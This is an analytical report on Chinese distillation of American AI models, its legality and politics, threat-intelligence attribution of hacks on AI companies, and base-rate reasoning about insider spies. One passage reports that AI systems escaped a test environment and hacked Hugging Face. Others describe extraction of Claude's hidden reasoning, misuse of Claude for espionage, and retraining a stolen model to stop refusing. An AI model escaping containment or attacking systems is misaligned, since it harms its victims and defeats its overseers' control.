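The agencies inferred from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. The scale is good evidence that the companies badly wanted the data, but weaker evidence of how much the data improved their models.

In February, Lambert estimated in Interconnects how much text the companies had collected. He guessed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, so the 16.4 million or so exchanges from Moonshot and MiniMax would total about 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, a model he worked on, had 20 billion. He concluded that so much data could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total less than 4 billion tokens, and he expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. The same method gives much larger totals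 for the exchanges Anthropic reported in September.

| Company and report | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Zhipu, September | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| DeepSeek, September | 12.1 million | 121 to 303 billion |
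| Moonshot, September | 23 million | 230 to 575 billion |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

The token counts are rough because software agents often resend the earlier conversation with each request, so the method may count some text many times. Developers also discard answers that are no use for training. Even if Alibaba kept only one token in 20, it would still have had several times as much text as the Olmo 3 set. Lambert wrote in February that he would not call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training, but he was judging from much smaller numbers than Anthropic has reported since.

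Post-training refines a model that already has general abilities from pretraining, in which it learns from trillions of words using a great deal of computing power. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected barriers to distillation to slow the smaller releases that depend on post-training, and limits on computing power to have a major impact on the pretraining of flagship models. The agencies wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Moonshot unveiled K3 in July, so the data could have helped only with the final stages of training.

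Distillation also cannot replace all of post-training. In reinforcement learning the student has to learn from its own attempts, and Lambert points out that generating them uses most of the computing power. He has also seen a teacher's answers make the student worse. Toner told senators in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation, but that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers are so close behind American ones.

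Properly measuring the effect of the American answers would require training the same model twice, with and without them, and comparing the results on held-out tests. DeepSeek published a similar comparison in its January 2025 paper on R1, using its own model as the teacher. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers produced with R1, and this student model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition. The same Qwen model solved 47% after large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher. The gain was large, but the student was small and the teacher was much stronger. A developer whose flagship model is already within months of the frontier would probably gain less.

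Anthropic says, without giving figures, that in its own research distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking work even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model. If so, distillation would matter for safety even if it did little to narrow the gap. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a lawyer, thinks the government should test such claims before it legislates, and suggests in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that CAISI measure whether distillation improves dangerous skills and whether existing open-weight models would help just as much.

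The strongest evidence that distillation helped Chinese AI companies is the reported slowdown at two of them when it became harder. People familiar with the companies told Reuters in late November that better safeguards had slowed Z.AI and Moonshot, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.AI had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 that month but missed the date, partly for this reason. Moonshot had started distilling models from Google and Meta instead. The sources were anonymous, and Z.AI faced other obstacles at the same time. Still, if the companies had barely benefited from distillation, better safeguards would not have delayed Z.AI's release or led Moonshot to switch to other models.

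The same report gives reasons to doubt that distillation is the core of Chinese AI progress. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 that week, built on an existing model with a new design. Moonshot worried most about computing power, because it expected the time between major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to chips abroad. The company has attributed K3's improvement to changes in its architecture, a self-interested but plausible explanation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the evidence better. Distillation seems to have become an important part of post-training at several Chinese companies, but the agencies have not shown that it is more than that.

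Anthropic has an interest in how this question is settled. It has long supported chip export controls, and the progress of Chinese developers is awkward for anyone who says the controls work. In its February announcement, Anthropic argued that this progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Both points favour the controls. The argument is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can attribute slow Chinese progress to the controls and fast progress to copying. Anthropic also has a commercial stake. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune that the company was asking the government for protection against Alibaba and other Chinese groups that could use distillation to close the gap cheaply.

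Anthropic is well placed to count requests to its own model from its logs, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. Anthropic is less well placed to judge how much the answers helped a model trained in Beijing, so its claims about the effect deserve more caution than its counts.

### Is it theft?

A distiller does not break into the developer's systems or copy its files, though American officials and companies often call distillation theft. Sokhansanj therefore asks what property distillation takes. He rules out copyright, because distillation does not copy a developer's software and the law does not treat an AI system as an author of its answers. He also considers patents a poor fit, and the American companies have not claimed that distillation infringes theirs.

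Trade-secret law is more promising for the companies. It protects valuable information that the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but the companies send ordinary answers to anyone with an account. The most helpful precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass copying of life insurance quotes from a public website. Each quote was public, but the defendants had allegedly taken enough of them to reproduce a valuable part of a private database. That case also involved allegations of copied software code, and Sokhansanj thinks it does not cover distillation. He concluded in July that a claim based on what the companies had described was very unlikely to succeed.

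He made an exception for hidden information such as full reasoning traces, which he had seen no evidence that distillers were obtaining. But Anthropic said in September that some attempts to extract Claude's reasoning had succeeded. OpenAI has said that it disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models, and it linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot. Companies try to keep these traces secret, but what a model writes when asked for its reasoning may not match the hidden original. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer, which produces new text rather than a copy of a secret. The trade-secret argument is stronger than it was in July, but no court has tested it on these facts.

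The way the developers got access may be easier to prosecute. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break this law merely by misusing information they are entitled to see, so breaching the terms of service is generally not enough. But in *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's details to get past the login checks on a public website. Sokhansanj thinks a developer could violate the Act by returning under a false identity after a company has cut it off. According to Anthropic, some resellers also used stolen credit cards and access keys. Using them is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers, but to convict a Chinese developer, prosecutors would probably have to show that it knew about the stolen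 cards or keys.

That leaves breach of contract, the clearest and most common violation. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the American companies have largely not enforced their terms against people who build competing models, and that American developers distil their rivals' models too. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he replied, "Partly." Lambert wants people to call the Chinese developers' conduct "jailbreaking or abuse", so that Congress does not restrict distillation, a standard technique, in order to punish the use of false identities.

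### Beijing's reply and Washington's threats

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American complaints a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", CNN reported after the advisory came out. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said that China's AI reflected the country's own scientific strength and that the United States should stop making "unfounded accusations". Neither the embassy nor Mao addressed the false accounts in the remarks quoted. Speaking privately in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to an American official. They made no concrete commitments.

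*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, makes a fuller case against the Americans. It accuses Washington of double standards, since Stanford and Berkeley researchers had trained well-known models on GPT-family outputs without anyone calling it theft. It also cites Composer 2, a coding model that the American company behind Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That comparison is weak, because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use. Its better example is Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. The settlement makes Anthropic's complaint awkward, but it has no bearing on whether the Chinese developers used false accounts.

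The US government has so far threatened more penalties for distillation than it has imposed. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, that would authorise sanctions. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms whose distillation "cross[es] the line into IP theft". By mid-October, the government had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

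Diplomacy is one reason for the delay. Kratsios issued his memorandum three weeks before Trump was due in Beijing, and the agencies published theirs the month Xi was due in Washington. Collins (2026) reported in June, in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, that between the two releases American officials nearly blacklisted DeepSeek for allegedly helping China's military and intelligence services, but that the White House held back to avoid raising tensions.

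The law is also unsettled. The State Department's October sanctions on Linwei Ding's start-up relied on a trade-secrets statute, which would cover distillers only if the answers or reasoning they collected count as trade secrets. The Commerce Department has more freedom because it can put a company on the Entity List without proving theft. A listing would restrict the company's purchases of American technology, but it would not by itself stop a reseller with false accounts from selling the company Claude's answers.

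## Intrusions into AI companies and their circle: threat-intelligence reports

Distillation gives a competitor only a model's answers, so getting its weights or the unpublished methods behind it takes an insider's help or a break-in. Most public knowledge of break-ins comes from security companies, which publish threat-intelligence reports on groups of hackers, their targets and their likely sponsors. These companies have linked Chinese groups to spying on American AI researchers and policy experts, but no one has publicly named a state behind the best-known thefts from AI companies and their suppliers.

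### How analysts attribute an intrusion

Analysts first group similar intrusions by comparing the servers and internet addresses the hackers used, their malicious software, their targets and the hours they worked. Any one of these clues can mislead. Hackers rent the same servers and copy each other's software, and the Russian hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted code that pointed to North Korea. Working hours that fit Beijing also fit Singapore, Taipei and Perth, which share its time zone. Several clues that agree over years are much harder to fake.

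Linking several intrusions to one group, identifying the group's country, and showing that a government gave the orders are separate steps that each need their own evidence. Suppose analysts are 95% sure that a group broke into Larkspur, the invented American company. They think there is an 80% chance that the group works from China and, if it does, a 50% chance that a state agency ordered the break-in. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 38%. A headline about "Chinese state hackers" would leave out how uncertain the last step is.

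Analysts usually state their confidence as low, moderate or high. In American intelligence practice the level describes the quality of the evidence, and even a high-confidence judgement can be wrong. Security companies use the same terms but have no common standard for applying them.

*Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes how hackers took emails from a North American medical research institution in a campaign that ran from September 2023 to November 2025. The three Google analysts' high confidence applies to their attribution of the campaign to "UNC6508", which is Google's own label for a cluster of activity. They link the cluster to China because its priorities match those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored spying.

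That link is plausible. The hackers automatically copied emails containing any of nearly 150 search terms, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*. The terms covered AI, drones, American military command in the Indo-Pacific and chikungunya, a viral disease that broke out in China's Guangdong province in July 2025 and would be an unusual interest for a criminal gang. But the search terms do not identify the agency that wanted the emails, or show that an agency asked for them beforehand.

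Outsiders can check only part of Google's findings. Google published technical traces that let other organisations look for the same malicious software on their own networks, but it did not name the victims. The hackers used only American internet addresses to reach the stolen emails and the administrator account they had taken over, and tracing those addresses would lead to hacked routers in the United States. Checking the link to China would require Google's private records of earlier campaigns.

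A skilled attack on an AI company can happen without a human attacker. In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI soon concluded that its own AI systems had escaped a test environment and carried it out (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*), so anyone who had blamed a foreign state in the first few days would have been wrong.

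### OpenAI and Anthropic

In the most important known intrusion into a frontier developer, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023. Toner uses the breach as her example of stolen algorithmic secrets. The New York Times, which revealed it in July 2024, reported that the hacker had taken details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told their staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

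The intruder took something valuable from OpenAI, but the company did not attribute the theft to a state. The Times wrote in its headline that the theft raised fears "that China could, too", a claim about vulnerability. OpenAI's belief about the hacker also deserves some caution, because the company had not given the FBI a chance to test it at the time.

In the 2024 case investigators did name China, but the hackers apparently got nothing. They used phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to obtain passwords or install malicious software. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported that they had written to fewer than 10 people connected with one leading American AI organisation, posing as a user having trouble with an AI tool. The security company Proofpoint, which found the campaign, called the hackers "Chinese-speaking", which does not identify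 their employer. That October OpenAI said a group it suspected was based in China had targeted its employees, and that its defences had stopped the emails before they reached company inboxes.

Two friendly intrusions in 2026, into OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that a hostile one could go further. Both companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. In July, three researchers from the firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's internal code repository in under 72 hours, after spending less than $3,000 on AI services. In October, the security start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents found flaws in ordinary sales and personnel software and reached salary data, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

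Anthropic said that Cathedral had not accessed its source code or model weights, and that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government, so an alarming report is good for its business. But Alex Stamos, a former head of Stanford's internet observatory who reviewed the findings for The Washington Post, thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

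TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that a senior Trump administration official said that if a new start-up could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. That is a reasonable inference about what Chinese hackers could do, but it is not evidence that they have done it. Where Cathedral got in is worrying, because a thief looking for algorithmic secrets may find them in the right Slack channel without needing access to the weights.

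### Suppliers

Frontier developers share valuable material with smaller companies, which may be easier to steal from. In spring 2026, hackers took four terabytes from the data supplier Mercor. Toner, who did not attribute the theft to any state, thinks they obtained a lot of material that could probably help train advanced models.

Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed the first on a well-known criminal group that hacks for money. In the second, an intruder entered through an outside cloud provider and reached datasets and other AI-related data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, says the first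 intruders had also reached some partially built AI models. Fireworks had not identified who was behind the second breach.

Criminals who steal training data may sell or publish it. Developers in any country could then obtain it, so a Chinese developer could acquire American data without any Chinese official having asked for it. A trace of Mercor's data in a Chinese model would therefore be poor evidence that China had hacked Mercor.

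Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September and covering the second quarter of the year, suggests that this kind of theft is spreading. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, state-sponsored spies and extortion gangs increasingly went after proprietary AI research and models. Their targets included hospitals, drug companies, media firms and military bodies as well as AI laboratories. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* reports that one gang took AI research data and in-house models from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish them unless the organisation paid.

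The extortion cases involve confirmed thefts but no named state. Google's example of espionage was again UNC6508. In June, Google's analysts had described it as a "China-nexus" group with AI among its many interests. Infosecurity Magazine later called it a Chinese "nation-state actor" that specifically targets proprietary AI research, though the underlying evidence had probably changed less than the wording.

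### Policy experts

In October 2026 Proofpoint reported on a group it calls TA419, which had been trying to steal passwords from people at American and Japanese think tanks, universities, law firms and defence contractors since 2025. In February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude. In July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker (Help Net Security, *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*, 2026).

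The July messages went to fewer than 10 people. One was Alex Engler, a former White House official, who found the invitation to join an AI policy project slightly "off" and checked with colleagues. KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* says that Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malicious software, its infrastructure and its choice of targets, which matched Chinese intelligence priorities. Proofpoint had found no confirmed break-in or leak, according to RBC-Ukraine, but warned that the campaign might be larger.

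Proofpoint thought the choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone". People who write about export controls don't have model weights, but they may know what the US government will restrict next. Governments routinely spy on each other's plans, and it would be misleading to count TA419's emails as thefts of AI technology. The Chinese government has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

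Even when a hacking group is correctly linked to the Chinese state, it can be unclear who chose the target. SecurityWeek reports that, according to Proofpoint, another group, TA415, operates in Chengdu as a private government contractor under the name Chengdu 404 and has ties to the contractor i-Soon. In March 2025, American prosecutors alleged that i-Soon sometimes hacked at the request of Chinese security agencies and sometimes hacked on its own initiative, then tried to sell them what it found. If a contractor stole Larkspur's training recipe on its own initiative and then offered it to a ministry, the theft would be state-linked but not state-directed, because the ministry had not asked for it.

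### Hackers who used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Anthropic's model Claude through accounts, under false pretences, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. They did not steal the model, although the campaign is often mentioned alongside thefts from AI companies. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Some of Claude's findings were false, so the hackers had to check its results.

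Anthropic did not publish its evidence for the attribution or the technical traces that other companies would need to look for the campaign, and several security researchers criticised it for that. As with its distillation findings, Anthropic could see the accounts and the requests but had to infer who employed the people behind them.

The case helps explain why a state might want a model's weights. Anthropic noticed the hackers and closed their accounts. It could not have cut off an agency running a stolen copy of Claude on the agency's own chips, and the agency could have trained the model to stop refusing requests.

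### Has a state stolen a frontier model's weights?

None of the intrusions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Mercor and Fireworks is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state. According to iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*, Google said in February 2026 that it had not observed advanced persistent threat groups (skilled, patient hackers who usually work for states) directly attacking frontier models or generative AI products in the last quarter of 2025. However, Google cannot see inside every competitor's network.

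A secret theft is harder to rule out. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. An owner who does notice may prefer to keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023, and an intelligence agency that learned of the theft from a spy would want to keep quiet too, to protect the spy. A Chinese company that sold access to a stolen model would face a high risk of exposure, because customers could recognise the model's behaviour, while a security agency that used the model privately would face much less. The lack of a confirmed public case is therefore fairly good evidence against commercial use of stolen weights, but weak evidence against secret use by a state.

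Model weights can leak without espionage. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum.

The usual scale for judging how well a company protects its model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The report lists 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

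| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough resources of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About 10 people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
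| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company reaches a higher security level by keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, limiting how fast data can leave the servers and monitoring its own staff. These measures slow research, which is one reason a company in a race may delay them. Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was out of reach at the time and that developers would need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

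Outsiders have to estimate how secure AI developers are, because the companies do not publish the details of their defences. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, which suggests a goal of around SL3. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, puts its fictional leading American company at SL2 in early 2026, working towards SL3, with defences against states "barely on the horizon". Both sources are more than a year old, and the companies have had strong reasons to improve their security since.

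More recently, three Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI's internal code after spending less than a third of RAND's SL2 budget. They did not reach the weights, which OpenAI may guard far better, so the result does not show that the company is at SL1. It does suggest that RAND's budgets are out of date, because AI agents now let a few people do work that used to take a larger team.

### Chinese accusations against American agencies

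China makes similar accusations, mostly against the National Security Agency (NSA). In September 2022 China's computer virus centre and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. They published more evidence than usual, listing 41 hacking tools, some of which matched NSA tools that had leaked online years earlier. They also said that almost all the activity fell within American working hours and stopped on American public holidays. American firms use the same methods, and their findings have the same weaknesses. Anyone could have downloaded the leaked tools, and working hours can't distinguish New York from Toronto, which is in the same time zone. Still, a reader who accepts this kind of evidence against China should give it some weight here too.

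In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a hacking campaign against the National Time Service Centre, which keeps the country's standard time. It said the Americans had first got into employees' phones in 2022 and later used 42 hacking tools. The centre is not an AI company. The accusation closest to AI came in January 2025, when DeepSeek said it was under large-scale attack just as its R1 model was making it famous. Chinese state media reported that the attacking internet addresses were in the United States. That is very weak evidence of US government involvement, since hackers everywhere use American machines. Flooding a website with traffic also doesn't give the attacker any of the company's technology.

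The best evidence of American hacking of a Chinese technology company comes from NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported from these documents that the NSA had broken into Huawei's headquarters network, read executives' emails and obtained source code for some products. The agency wanted to learn whether Huawei worked for the Chinese army, and to exploit Huawei equipment to spy on other countries. American officials replied that they did not pass stolen secrets to American companies, and the published documents do not show that they did. Beijing can still cite Huawei as a documented case of a state agency taking source code from a foreign technology company.

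### Who publishes the reports

Companies in the US and allied countries publish most of the widely read threat-intelligence reports. They see what happens to their customers, who are mostly in the West. Google can examine a Gmail account that hackers used, and Proofpoint can examine emails sent to an American think tank. Neither has a comparable view of DeepSeek's network. If American hackers broke into a Chinese AI company, the company would probably report it to the Chinese authorities, who might not disclose it.

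Commercial interests also affect which intrusions security firms report publicly. Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay found in *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2021) that these reports under-represent attacks on civil society groups, which can rarely pay for the firms' services. American firms that sell to the Pentagon also have little to gain from exposing American operations. Much of the detailed public work on suspected NSA hacking has come from Kaspersky, a Russian company that the US government banned in 2024 from selling its software in the United States.

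Chinese security companies do not make up for this, because they depend on Beijing's goodwill and many of their accusations repeat material that American leakers had already made public. The published cases can therefore show that Chinese groups have targeted American AI researchers and policy experts, but not that China hacks American AI companies more than the United States hacks Chinese ones.

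## How common it is: counts, surveys and insiders' estimates

Nobody has published a count of foreign agents inside American AI companies. Officials and researchers have counted suspicious approaches to defence contractors, reported espionage cases and prosecutions, and a few insiders have offered guesses. These figures make it plausible that China and other states have agents in the leading companies. But even the alarming guesses imply that agents are rare, and if they are, most employees who come under suspicion will be innocent.

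### What the official tallies count

The largest tally comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at American companies cleared to handle classified information. In fiscal year 2025 it identified about 2,900 incidents in which foreigners tried to get sensitive information or technology from cleared companies and universities, about 7% more than the year before, according to Key4biz's account of a New York Times investigation.

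DCSA screens a much larger number of reports from the companies. Its director, David Cattler, said that it had received more than 32,000 in a year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). Another official cited 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports out of 30,000 in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*. These figures imply that DCSA considers about 9% to 17% of the reports serious or credible.

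The number of reports has grown from nearly 24,000 in fiscal 2021 (HSToday). Foreign spies may have become more active, or companies may have become better at reporting them. Many of the attempts are modest. The most common method, sending a cleared company a résumé, accounted for 28% of them (DCSA, 2026). The 2,900 incidents cover every foreign country and include failed attempts, so they do not show how often China obtained anything. They also leave out any AI company, or part of one, that does no classified work.

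The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. About 69 date from before Xi Jinping took office in late 2012 and about 155 from afterwards. EESC, a Lithuanian research centre, says the list runs to 2023, which would mean a rise from about five cases a year to about 14. CSIS cautions that the growth could come from more spying or from more public reporting, and describes its list as "more anecdotal than we would like".

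The entries vary enormously in size, from a single engineer with a seed company's secrets to break-ins at 48 or more chemical and defence companies. Some events seem to appear twice. CSIS lists the theft of space shuttle data from NASA under both April 2005 and April 2006 in almost the same words, and it lists the same probing of 23 gas pipeline companies twice. A few duplicates hardly change the total, but they show why small differences between such lists mean little. The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) had counted 274 cases five years earlier, because it included Chinese espionage worldwide.

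Where CSIS could identify the actor and the intent, 49% of incidents directly involved Chinese military or government employees. That is much stronger evidence of state direction than anything in the public AI cases. But the figure doesn't measure the state's share of all technology theft, because CSIS set out to list the work of Chinese intelligence officers and their agents. It left out smuggling and more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese entities of stealing intellectual property. If CSIS had included those lawsuits and none had involved an official, the share would have been less than 8%.

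The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce departments launched in February 2023, produced a much smaller number. Its prosecutors had charged 25 criminal cases by December 2024 (Axelrod, *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*, 2024), and the count was 26 a few weeks later (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Enforcement Releases 2024 Year in Review*, 2025). The strike force also pursued Russian and Iranian buyers, although news reports often cite the 25 cases in stories about China. Of the first 14 cases, seven concerned Russia, four China and three Iran (U.S. Department of Justice, *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year*, 2024). Three of the four China cases were against former employees of American companies, including an Apple engineer accused of taking source code for self-driving cars.

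The Trump administration has since disbanded the strike force, the New York Times reported in December 2026. The White House did not answer the newspaper's questions about this, but said that counterintelligence arrests rose by 42% in 2025. The published accounts include no breakdown by country or industry, so the increase cannot be compared with the strike force's cases.

### Estimates from inside the companies

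In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David he was 90% sure that China already had spies in both companies. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar "90% seguro"* (2026) reports that he named nobody, said he did not want a "witch hunt", and admitted he was no expert on security procedures. He said colleagues talked about the subject, sometimes as a joke.

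UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* notes that Coxon offered no evidence. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3. His objection has some force, since an accusation that names no one can cast suspicion on every Chinese colleague. Coxon expected the government to bar Chinese nationals from the companies, and said this was sad because they were his friends.

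His 90% is best read as an inference from motive and opportunity. China has a large intelligence service and good reasons to want the companies' secrets, and NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports his view that the companies vet their staff far less than defence contractors do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reasoned similarly in March 2025. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reports that he assumed foreign spies had already obtained sensitive information from American AI companies. Two well-placed people sharing an assumption is some evidence, but neither has described a spy who was caught. Amodei was also asking the government for help with security at the time.

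*Silicon Valley's A.I. Giants Have Become Prize Targets for Spies* (The New York Times, 2026) reports a claim closer to observation. A member of Google's security team said that suspected "honey traps", in which someone uses romance or friendship to get secrets, had nearly doubled in a year. Many were aimed at people in Google's AI division. One engineer met a woman at a New York gym who said she came from a town near his and shared his love of climbing. He turned down dinner, met her again the next day near his hotel, and reported her. Google's security staff told him she was very probably a spy.

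"Nearly doubled" is hard to interpret without the starting number, which might have been five or 500. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also gave their staff new warnings about strangers in 2026, and people who have just been warned about honey traps are likely to report more odd encounters. OpenAI's training includes the example of a spy who brings a child to a playground to befriend an employee, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by Mint. Staff who hear that example will probably become suspicious of some ordinary parents. The reported cases also do not all point to China. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) quotes the Times as saying that the threat also comes from Russia, the Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors.

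Security consultants give larger multiples. After prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee over a hidden recorder, Randy Watt, whose firm carries out threat assessments for companies, said that catching one person "means there are half a dozen out there". He gave no data for the ratio, and his firm has a commercial interest in a high estimate. Prosecutors said they had no evidence that the employee worked for a foreign government, so it is unclear whether Watt's estimate refers to foreign agents or to insiders of any kind.

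### Why spies can be likely and suspects innocent

Suppose that Larkspur, the invented American AI company, has 5,000 employees, and that one person in 2,000 in its industry is a foreign agent. The true rate is unknown. If each employee independently has the same chance *p* of being an agent, the chance that a company of *n* people has at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Larkspur this is 1 − (1,999/2,000)^5,000, or about 92%. Companies of that size would have 2.5 agents on average.

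By the same formula, a 90% chance of at least one agent among 5,000 people implies a rate of about one in 2,200. So someone could agree with Coxon completely and still believe that more than 99.9% of the staff are not agents.

Now suppose that Larkspur screens everyone with a test that is right 95% of the time, for agents and innocent people alike. It catches two or three agents, on average. It also flags 5% of the 4,997 or 4,998 innocent employees, which is about 250 people. Fewer than one in 100 of those flagged is an agent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

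share of flagged people who are agents = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)) ≈ 0.9%

The number of innocent people flagged barely changes when the assumed rate of spying does.

| Assumed rate of agents | Chance of at least one among 5,000 | Agents flagged, on average | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | Over 99.9% | 9.5 | About 250 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 92% | 2.4 | About 250 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 0.2 | About 250 |

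No real test for spies is known to be right 95% of the time. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council considered a similar example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. Even on generous assumptions about its accuracy, a polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag about 1,600 innocent people. If it were set to flag fewer people, it would wrongly flag only about 40 but miss eight of the ten spies.

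CSIS considers nationality a predictor of espionage, because people who plan to return to China or have close family there are easier to recruit or coerce. It says that ethnicity is not a predictor and that Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruited. Larkspur could therefore test only its Chinese nationals. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and, as the best case for this approach, that they include every agent. The 95% test would then flag about 50 innocent people for every two or three agents. That is an improvement, but about 95% of the suspects would still be innocent. If Larkspur dismissed all 1,000, it would lose more than 997 honest employees, and Beijing could respond by recruiting someone of another nationality. In a tenth of the CSIS incidents where the actor was known, that person was not Chinese.

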